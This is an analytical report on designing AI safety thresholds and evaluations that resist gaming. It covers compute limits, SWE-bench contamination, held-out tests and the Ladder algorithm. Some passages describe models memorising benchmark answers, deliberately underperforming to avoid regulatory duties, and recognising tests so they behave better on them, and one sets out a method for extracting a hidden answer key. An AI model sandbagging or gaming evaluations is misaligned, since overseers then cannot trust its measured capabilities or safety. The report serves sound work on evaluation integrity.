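There is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a model below a legal computing threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, and they quote a legal scholar, Sandra Wachter, who argues that the threshold gives providers a reason to do it. Distillation and efficient training also save money, so developers have reason to use them even without a threshold.

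Bunching would be hard to detect here. Gruber and colleagues had data on millions of hospital visits, whereas only a few dozen models are near the limits. Most well-known commercial developers don't publish their training totals, so outsiders must estimate them. These estimates are too imprecise to show which side of the limit a model is on if it is estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵. A regulator with access to the true totals could look for a cluster just below the limit, but would also need internal records to learn why it was there.

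Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the measure is crude. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, argued in 2024 that training compute should be a first filter that picks out models for closer examination but doesn't decide what safeguards they need. One advantage is that a developer can calculate the total before training begins, so a regulator can prepare before the model exists. The calculation also doesn't require agreement on what counts as a harmful answer. A high threshold spares universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs.

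Training compute is also harder to game than a refusal score in one respect, because reducing it usually makes a model less capable. That protection weakens as techniques such as distillation improve. Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep the thresholds but adjust the compute count for these techniques.

A compute threshold used as a filter does little harm when it catches a safe model, because the developer only has to do some unnecessary evaluations. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so the filter is only reasonable if regulators have another way to find such models. The AI Act partly provides one by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It also lets the provider of a model above the threshold argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

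### Clearer lines and weak minimums

A computing limit is unusually precise, and precision may itself encourage bunching. The single-author paper *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation. All its data are synthetic, so it shows only what can follow from its assumptions. In each run, 80 simulated firms choose repeatedly among seven strategies that range from exceeding a rule's requirements to openly breaking it. They learn from their own profits and copy successful rivals.

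In the model, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the legal line under a vague rule. Under a machine-readable rule, which firms could test themselves against, 41.1% did, and harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the model's scale. The study measured firms' actual conduct separately from the signal the regulator sees, because a more precise signal can make firms look more tightly clustered even if they haven't moved. But the model also assumes that machine-readable rules make copying faster and loopholes more harmful. With only the more precise signal, clustering was 37.6%, so most of the increase came from the assumptions about copying and loopholes.

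Updating the rule in response to harm or clustering reduced harm slightly, to 0.194, and left clustering almost unchanged at 40.9%. A third design added random audits of firms near the line and an *outcome guardrail*, which triggered action when there were signs of actual harm even if the firm had met the formal rule. The expected number of audits stayed the same, but clustering fell to 38.0% and harm to 0.177.

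He then removed each feature in turn. Harm rose to 0.197 without the guardrail but only to 0.179 without the randomisation, so the guardrail accounted for most of the reduction in harm. When he removed both features and increased the number of audits by a third, harm was 0.196. The guardrail works only if the regulator can observe harm, which is harder for rare AI disasters than for frequent consumer complaints.

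The effect of a threshold also depends on its level and on who has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a weak minimum standard can make a product less safe than no standard. In the model, a general developer builds an AI system and invests in its safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

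In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to reach at least 0.49. The general developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist still makes a tiny profit by doing all the work itself. Safety falls to 0.49, the general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. With a minimum of 0.4, the same thing happens and safety falls further, to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a lower one changes nothing.

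The model assumes that safety is a single number that regulators can observe exactly and that customers will pay for, which is seldom true of AI. It still shows a risk in regulating only the companies that adapt an AI model. The European and American computing thresholds mostly put duties on the original developer, so they are less exposed to this problem. Laufer and colleagues find that standards for both firms can work better than standards for only one. In the same example, minimums of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist raise safety to 1 and each firm's profit to 0.25, because each firm can count on the other to do its share.

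## Anchoring, lock-in and the timing of standards

A poorly founded number can last for decades even if nobody games it. Officials and buyers start from it when they make later judgements, and it becomes hard to replace once laws, contracts and records refer to it. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, for example, remained in use after the executive order that introduced it was revoked. But if regulators waited for better measures before setting any standard, companies would go on testing their systems however they liked.

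### The pull of a first number

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. In the best-known experiment on it, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers. The wheel was numbered from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked each person whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65 (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

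Later experiments mostly confirm that anchoring exists, though its size depends on the kind of number. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. For one question, they told some participants that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. On all four questions, the two groups' estimates differed by more than one standard deviation, a very large effect for a psychology experiment. But both statements about the distance were true, so participants could reasonably treat them as hints. Plainly irrelevant numbers seem to affect the prices people will accept less reliably. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated a well-known experiment on how much money people want for listening to an unpleasant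 noise, and found a much weaker effect than the original.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the anchoring effect. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 gave sentences averaging about 5.3 months, and those who rolled a 9 averaged about 7.8.

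A committee that starts from China's 95% refusal rate might similarly argue over 93% or 97% and never consider 99.9%. If people sent a chatbot a million harmful requests a year, it would fail to refuse 50,000 of them at 95% but only 1,000 at 99.9%. Starting from another regulator's number can still be sensible, because that regulator may have had good reasons for it, but later committees might wrongly assume that it did.

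### Mistaking the measure for the goal

People can also start treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for, which management researchers call *surrogation*. For example, a manager who is supposed to satisfy customers may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave people in the role of managers a strategy to pursue and measures of their progress. Participants tended to act as if the measures were the strategy, even when maximising a measure worked against the strategy. This tendency was stronger when their pay depended on one measure than when it depended on several. It also persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure cost participants money, so self-interest can't fully explain the behaviour.

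*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) found that managers surrogated less when they had helped to choose the strategy. Just discussing it did not have the same effect. In *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2021), Black, Meservy and colleagues found that managers can start to surrogate as soon as they see a measure, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. A regulator that receives only a refusal score for each chatbot could come to think of 95% as the meaning of "safe", even if it has no reason to favour the companies.

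These experiments can't show how often this happens in a government agency. Participants usually decided quickly and never had to defend their answers in court. A regulator may take years over a rule, usually has to publish its reasons, and hears from companies and campaigners who would gladly expose a weak number. But discussion doesn't necessarily reduce anchoring. Whyte and Sebenius (1997), in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, found that groups were about as prone to it as individuals. Agencies also eventually lose the officials who remember how weak a number was.

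The American bank Wells Fargo is a plausible case of surrogation in a large organisation. Harris and Tayler (2019) argue in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* that the bank let a sales measure, the number of products each customer held, replace its strategy of building long-term relationships. Its staff opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. But this is one scandal explained after the event, and the staff were also gaming their sales targets.

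### One in a million

American environmental regulators often treat a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as negligible. The figure came from a narrow problem in food law. Congress had banned additives that cause cancer in animals, but in 1962 it made an exception for drugs given to livestock if an approved test found no residue in the meat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how sensitive the test should be, because a crude test would miss dangerous residues and a very sensitive one might find harmless traces in almost anything.

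The FDA decided that some cancer risks are too small to worry about. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a 1985 article on the policy, the agency proposed requiring tests that could detect any residue posing a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk under very cautious assumptions.

An earlier paper, Mantel and Bryan (1961), developed a way of estimating small cancer risks from animal experiments. It used a much stricter figure, defining "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million, and did not derive that number from anything. The story that Mantel and Bryan pulled it out of a hat is second-hand. The FDA began with their figure but loosened it to 1 in a million in its final rule of 1977. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, a collection of extracts from the FDA's documents, quotes the agency's reason, which was that a risk at that level is "of insignificant public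 health concern". The agency also noted that the average yearly risk of dying in a motor vehicle accident was about 1 in 4,000.

At that rate, about 1.7% of people would die in a vehicle accident over 70 years, roughly 17,000 times the FDA's limit. The comparison shows that one in a million is small, but it would have supported a limit of one in 100,000 almost as well. The FDA also did not stay close to the first number it had, which is evidence against a simple anchoring explanation.

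The new number lasted longer. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene in workplaces because the regulator had not shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes this ruling as a major push for agencies to put numbers on risk, and the FDA's figure was already available. After another court ruling in 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a general air pollution policy with two risk levels, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, but the agency would aim for no more than one in a million for as many people as possible. *The meat processing exposome in Africa* gives the same two numbers as the limits that regulators typically use.

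*The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) describes a one-in-a-million risk as a common standard for hazardous waste cleanup that has a major economic effect. When Kelly asked agencies where the number came from, someone at a federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." She concluded that the figure had no scientific or regulatory basis and that agencies applied it regardless of the available data.

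Part of this criticism goes too far. No experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable, so any limit has to rest on a value judgement, and the FDA did publish one. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* traces the one-in-a-million figure to the agency's search for a number essentially equivalent to zero, and notes that each of us has about the same chance of dying in any given hour. The figure is reasonable for that purpose, but it is less obviously right for deciding how much to spend on cleaning up a particular site, because the money might prevent more deaths elsewhere.

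It is also almost impossible to tell when the number has failed. Roughly 400,000 of every million Americans get a cancer diagnosis at some point in their lives, so nobody could detect one extra case per million by counting. If an AI safety threshold covers rare disasters, critics could find it similarly hard to show that it has failed.

### Why a better standard may not win

Economists use the term *path dependence* when early events, including accidental ones, limit later choices. Paul David's example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) was the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned the QWERTY layout because most offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because most typists knew the layout. David argued that this cycle kept QWERTY in use even after August Dvorak patented a better layout in the 1930s.

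Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed mathematically how people can get locked in to the worse of two technologies. The same can happen with safety tests. Suppose hospitals choose one after another between two tests. Test A is worth 10 to the first hospital that requires it, and each earlier user adds 1 to its value for the next, because there are more results to compare. Test B starts at 6, but each earlier user adds 3. The first hospital chooses A. The second gets 11 from A and still only 6 from B, so it chooses A too, and so does every hospital after it. Each choice is sensible, but together the hospitals get stuck with the test that is worse in the long run. If the first three had chosen B, the fourth would have gotten 15 from it, instead of the 13 it gets from A.

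Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised the main objection in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The most favourable results came from a badly documented US Navy experiment in which Dvorak may have been involved, while a government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued more generally that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, somebody can profit by organising the switch, for instance by subsidising the first users, and that if it is worth less, keeping the old standard isn't a mistake.

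This argument is less convincing for safety tests. The people whom an unsafe system would harm have the most to gain from a better test, but they can't easily get together to pay for the switch. Regulators, however, can order everyone to switch at once, which no typewriter company could do. The EU did so when it replaced its emissions test for cars, though only about a decade after the gap between official and real emissions began to grow.

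Part of the cost of replacing an AI safety score is repeating tests that companies have already paid for. A developer with ten approved chatbots would have to test all ten again, and some might fail. Its rivals would face the same expense, so the companies could all oppose the change even if they thought the new test was better.

A new test also makes it harder to compare results over time. In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded the software and raised the limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models did significantly better as a result, so Epoch retested the most important ones and removed the older results from its default graph. A regulator that made such a change would have to decide how to treat products that had failed the old version but might pass the new one.

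A number becomes even harder to change once a law refers to it, because legislators may have to amend the statute. A company that bought equipment or signed contracts to meet the old number can also complain that the government has changed the rules.

### A coding benchmark and its successor

SWE-bench Verified became an industry standard without any law requiring its use. It measures coding ability, so a high score isn't evidence that a model is safe. But OpenAI used it, with other tests, to judge whether a model could act autonomously enough to reach a "Medium" level of risk. For that purpose, a higher score indicated greater risk.

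Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In the original 2023 version, many tests rejected correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks, with three people looking at each. They threw out 68.3%, and OpenAI picked 500 from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the old set and 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

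AI developers quickly made the benchmark a standard part of their new model announcements. On 19 February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list" (Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Four days later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other AI developers to stop too.

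It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name not given in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The flawed tasks make up 16% of the full 500, even though three developers had approved each one in 2024.

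OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce official solutions or exact details of some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

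Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still displays it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published five months after OpenAI's request, still has a section on the benchmark. Keeping it can be reasonable, since an old benchmark lets readers compare a new model with earlier ones. OpenAI also competes with the companies it was asking to stop.

Vals AI no longer runs *SWE-bench Verified* on new models because the top scores are so high. Its final table, from September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%, or about 15 failures in 500 tasks. If OpenAI's audit was right and nobody has since repaired the tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required.

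In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July it withdrew that recommendation too, after a similar audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review using AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%. The top score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that top score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete solutions pass.

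OpenAI could withdraw both benchmarks by publishing a web page. If a law passed in 2024 had named SWE-bench Verified, legislators would have had to amend it in early 2026, and again that summer if they had switched to the successor OpenAI recommended. The case also shows that retiring a bad measure isn't enough. OpenAI knew what had gone wrong with the first benchmark, but the successor had many of the same faults.

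### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

People who want to wait argue that a standard can't be better than the measurement behind it. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". A weak standard can also make people feel safer than they are. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, worry that this could reduce vigilance and divert money from better ways of managing risk. They add that extra procedures could discourage new testers and leave less room to try new methods. Changing a standard that turns out to be wrong also costs money.

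Waiting to set a standard also causes problems. A law that requires "adequate evaluation" without defining it leaves careful companies unsure how to comply and makes it hard for a regulator to prove that a careless one broke the law. Companies also run their tests differently, so outsiders can't compare the results. Epoch AI notes that even on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 public tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that solves 358 tasks scores 75% out of 477 but only 72% out of 500. Omissions usually change scores by less than this, and Epoch thinks its own make almost no difference, but outsiders can't check the effect of omissions in a company's private safety tests.

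If public bodies don't write standards, large companies may write them instead. OpenAI chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its rivals reported their results on them. There is no sign that OpenAI rigged the selection, and it published the flaws it found. But a company that writes a safety standard can choose tests that suit its own products, and smaller companies then have to follow methods they had no say in.

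A government could partly satisfy both sides by standardising test methods before it sets any pass mark, since a pass mark makes false assurance and expensive revisions worse. NIST's plan, which sorts topics by how urgently people need a standard and how ready the science is, gives this compromise some support.

| NIST's category | Examples relevant to safety scores |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready for standards | Terminology, measurement methods and metrics, management of risk |
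| Needs more scientific work or maturity first | Test datasets, procedures for checking that companies meet a standard |
| Needs significant foundational work | Methods for explaining why an AI system behaved as it did |

NIST puts measurement methods in the top category even though the measurements are weak, but it mainly had general methods in mind, such as ways to demonstrate validity and tests for bias. It says that more study may be needed on how to organise attacks on a model, how to measure whether safeguards work, and which tests suit risks to safety. A 95% refusal threshold would need agreement on several of these. It would also need an agreed set of requests and a procedure for certifying the results, both of which are in the second category. NIST made these judgements in July 2024 without a formal scoring method, and expected to revise them.

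Paskov and colleagues want to start setting standards early but keep them easy to change. They propose a taskforce of independent researchers, within the bodies that the EU's AI Act created, that would publish standards for evaluating general-purpose models and update them about once a year. It would also approve outside testers and check their work. Its standards would cover whether a result is sound, whether it holds outside the test, and whether others can reproduce it and run the same test on their own equipment. They admit that bureaucracy could slow the taskforce down and that it may struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Frequent updates would also make results from different years harder to compare, which is one reason old tests stay in use.

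The EU already has an official way for companies to meet legal requirements by following technical standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write *harmonised standards*. Once it has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves, so even a company with a better test has a reason to stay with the official one.

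The standards for the AI Act are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October. Partly because of such delays, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It did not postpone the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, but the code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that a standard would. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 refers to the company's own compliance framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces risks under both the European code and California's law.

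## Making a published measure harder to game

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, so AI models could learn some of the answers in training, but anyone could also examine the tasks and find the faulty ones. An organisation that designs a safety score has to decide how much of the test to reveal, how much to tell developers about their results, and how to combine several scores. Some of these choices make gaming much harder, but all of them have drawbacks.

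### Keeping the questions hidden

A *held-out test* uses material that the tester keeps from the developers of the systems being tested. This stops developers from training on the questions, which is the most direct kind of gaming, and keeps the questions from getting into training data by accident.

In July 2026 NIST launched a programme of held-out tests called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations supply unpublished data, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It plans to publish a leaderboard with the uncertainty of each score. The road map describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026).

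According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the three sets of trials consist of 641 on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on human genetic variants, and 3,000 on spotting emergencies in images. None covers the dangers of frontier AI. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can stay away.

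DualChem is closer to a safety test. Scale AI, which builds AI evaluations, developed it with the US government's AI standards centre at NIST, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It has 600 held-out chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports Scale's results for about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

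A model that answers more chemistry questions correctly may be more useful to a student and also to a poisoner, and hiding the questions doesn't make its score easier to interpret. If a regulator imposed extra duties on models above a certain accuracy, a developer could avoid them without seeing the test by training its model to do badly on chemistry questions in general.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, keeps the prompts in its official test private. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that this discourages developers from fitting a system to the test, while a public set of practice prompts helps them improve their systems. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released the benchmark in December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). For each language, it has 12,000 private prompts and 12,000 public ones,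 covering 12 kinds of hazard from violent crime to defamation. A group of AI models marks the answers.

Comparing results on the two sets also reveals some gaming. If a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 0.2% of the practice prompts and 2% of the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the practice set. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. It also can't detect a chatbot that has learned to handle only this style of prompt, because that chatbot would do well on both sets. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges that experts wrote all the prompts to be clear-cut and that none came from real users.

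Keeping questions hidden is also difficult. If a chatbot runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could store them. Running the model on the tester's own machines avoids this, but the developer then has to hand over very valuable software.

### Grades that move with the field

A fixed pass mark can become too easy as models improve. AILuminate addresses this by comparing most systems with a reference, which MLCommons builds from the two best-performing small models with freely available weights. The table shows what the grades would mean if the reference gave unacceptable answers 2% of the time, and if a newer one did so 1% of the time.

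| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers, reference at 2% | Unacceptable answers, reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
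| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 6% | Over 3% |

An unchanged chatbot with a rate of 0.8% would fall from Very Good to Good when the reference changed. Changing the reference keeps pressure on developers, but "Good" means only that a system is about as safe as its competitors, which may not be safe enough. A buyer who writes "Good" into a contract also needs to specify the test version. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) already cites version 1.4 of the AILuminate assessment standard.

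### What a hidden test gives away

Even when a test's answers are secret, each reported score reveals a little about them. Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions and participants can submit answers as often as they like. If a participant changes one answer and the score rises by a quarter of a percentage point, the new answer is right. If the score falls, the old answer was right. By changing each answer in turn, the participant can work out the whole answer key in 401 submissions without learning anything about the subject.

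*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack. The participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that get at least half the questions right, and then takes the majority answer to each question. Each of these sets is slightly better than chance, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. On a test with 4,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions should be enough to score about 61%, although the participant would still get only 50% on new questions.

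An AI developer is unlikely to submit random answers, but it will gradually fit its chatbot to the test in a similar way if it tries a hundred versions and keeps every change that raises the hidden score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best. It uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, written η, and starts with no published result.
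2. When a submission arrives, the organiser calculates its error rate on the hidden data.
3. If this is lower than the last published rate by more than η, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. If not, the organiser publishes the old rate again.

With a margin of one percentage point and a published error rate of 10%, a submission with an error rate of 9.4% leaves the published rate unchanged, while one with 8.7% moves it to 9%. Gaming the measure by changing one answer at a time no longer works, because each correct guess improves the result by much less than the margin.

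Blum and Hardt measure the *leaderboard error*, which is the largest gap that ever opens between the published rate and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With k submissions and n test questions, a suitable margin very probably keeps it below a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard that reports every score almost exactly, their attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. For a test with 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies that error by 10 but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 11%.

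The guarantee is still loose for a test of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the published rate is within about 22 percentage points of the true rate. The Ladder did much better when they simulated the attack, which introduced only a small bias. They used a version that sets its own margin from the statistical noise in each comparison.

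When the Ladder was used to rerun a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, with 1,785 submissions, the rankings hardly changed and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants had done little overfitting in that contest, so the result is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but it doesn't show how much gaming the Ladder would prevent.

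The Ladder also can't remove luck. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k / n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance. A developer that enters ten equally good chatbots will still benefit a little from chance. Participants can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. With the same data, eight accounts roughly double the possible error.

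The main drawback is that honest developers learn less. A developer that fixes a small but real fault may see no change in its score, and it won't know which requests got through. AILuminate's five broad grades have a similar effect. Its practice prompts partly make up for this, because developers can study their failures on them as often as they like.

### When to announce what will be tested

If developers know exactly what a test will cover, they may fix only that. Keeping the subject secret could prevent this, but it can backfire when the tester can check very little. Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004) explains why with an example about speeding.

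Suppose there are Z miles of road and enough police to patrol G of them. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of K if caught. If the police keep their locations secret, the expected fine is K × G/Z per mile. Drivers speed everywhere if this is less than V, and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on the G patrolled miles, as long as K is greater than V, and speed on the rest. It is therefore better to announce the locations when

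K × G/Z < V < K

and to keep them secret when K × G/Z is greater than V.

The same calculation works for a safety test. Suppose a chatbot is vulnerable to 100 kinds of misuse. Each costs the developer €1 million to fix, and the regulator charges €5 million for each unfixed kind that it finds. In the table, the developer is assumed to care only about money.

| Kinds tested | What the developer knows | Expected penalty for an unfixed kind | Kinds it fixes |
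|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exactly which 10 | €5 million for those, nothing for the rest | 10 |
| 10 | Any of the 100 could come up | €0.5 million | 0 |
| 10 | The 10 will come from a list of 49 | About €1.02 million for those on the list | 49 |
| 30 | Any of the 100 could come up | €1.5 million | 100 |

The third row uses Lazear's more general version, in which the tester declares some items eligible and others off limits. With the same ten tests, publishing a list of 49 kinds leads to almost five times as many fixes as announcing the exact ten. The list has to be shorter when fixes are more expensive. If each fix costs €3 million, the developer would stop fixing anything once the list exceeded 16 kinds. Lazear likewise concludes in the published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), that incentives should be more concentrated for people who find it harder to act.

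A higher penalty can replace more testing. If the regulator charged €20 million in this example, ten secret tests would be enough to get all 100 kinds fixed. But if the regulator can't increase either the penalty or the number of tests, secrecy may produce only income from fines. Lazear points out that a tax authority with few auditors collects more money by keeping its audit plans secret, even though everyone cheats. A regulator that kept its own fines would also be tempted to keep its tests secret.

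Nobody seems to have tested this model on AI developers. It assumes that the developer knows the odds and that all kinds of misuse matter equally. If one of the 100 is help with a nerve agent, the regulator should test for it every time and say so. The evidence for unpredictable testing is mixed. Europe's road tests made it much harder for cars to detect an emissions test, but random audits did little to reduce harm in He's simulation.

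A tester can also publish the whole pool of questions and draw a few at random for each test. Education Next's *Why Not Have Open Tests?* recommends this for schools, partly because outsiders could then suggest improvements to the questions. It is riskier for AI because a model can memorise 50,000 questions, which no pupil could do. The pool would have to be so large and varied that learning all of it amounted to learning the subject.

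### Averages and minimums

A single score encourages developers to neglect whatever it leaves out, so a tester may want several scores and then has to decide how to combine them. The table shows two imaginary chatbots with four scores each.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 99 | 84 |
| Resists jailbreaks | 58 | 82 |
| Does its work without cheating | 97 | 83 |
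| Answers harmless requests | 98 | 83 |
| Average | 88 | 83 |
| Passes if the average must be 85 | Yes | No |
| Passes if every score must be 80 | No | Yes |

A rule based on the average admits A and rejects B, while a minimum for each score does the opposite. The minimum seems better here, because attackers will use jailbreaks if they work, however well A does on everything else. The average also gives developers a reason to improve whichever score is easiest to raise, while minimums require A's developer to work on jailbreaks.

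A second measure can reveal problems that the first one misses. In MLCommons's AILuminate tests, all 39 models did worse under attack than with ordinary prompts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that in recent studies, training methods meant to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A tester who measured only the first quality would record only the improvement.

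Bad luck affects results more when a system must reach a minimum on every measure than when its scores are averaged. If a chatbot is good enough on all four measures but has an independent 10% chance of failing each test by accident, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one. With 12 measures, like AILuminate's 12 hazards, that rises to 72%. The tester can reduce this risk with longer tests, which cost more, or with retakes, which also give unsafe systems more chances to pass. Minimums also give developers little reason to score above 80 on any measure.

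Adding measures helps much less if they share errors. In the earlier example of a lucky score, a system that scored 3 had an expected true safety of 1.5. If it averaged 3 over four tests with independent errors, the estimate would rise to 2.4. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut the error variance only from 1 to 0.85, and the estimate would rise only to 1.62. Errors will probably be correlated if all four tests use similar prompts or the same AI model to mark the answers.

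Some measures add no information because every model passes them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult tasks. A score that averages old and new tasks would hide part of that progress.

Developers can also game a whole set of measures. A chatbot that recognises tests in general could improve its behaviour on all four. The developer can also do just enough to meet each minimum, or lobby to leave out the measure it finds hardest. And the set may still miss the main danger. AILuminate's safety test covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, so even 12 good grades don't show how a system behaves as an agent. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a separate project to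 develop tests for agents.

Readers may look at only one score even when several are published. When MLCommons announced the first version of its AI safety benchmark in 2024, its members wrote in IEEE Spectrum that each report would be a pyramid, with a single grade at the top, grades for each hazard below it and the details at the bottom. This is convenient for policymakers, but a contract will probably refer to the top grade.

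### Comparing scores with real use

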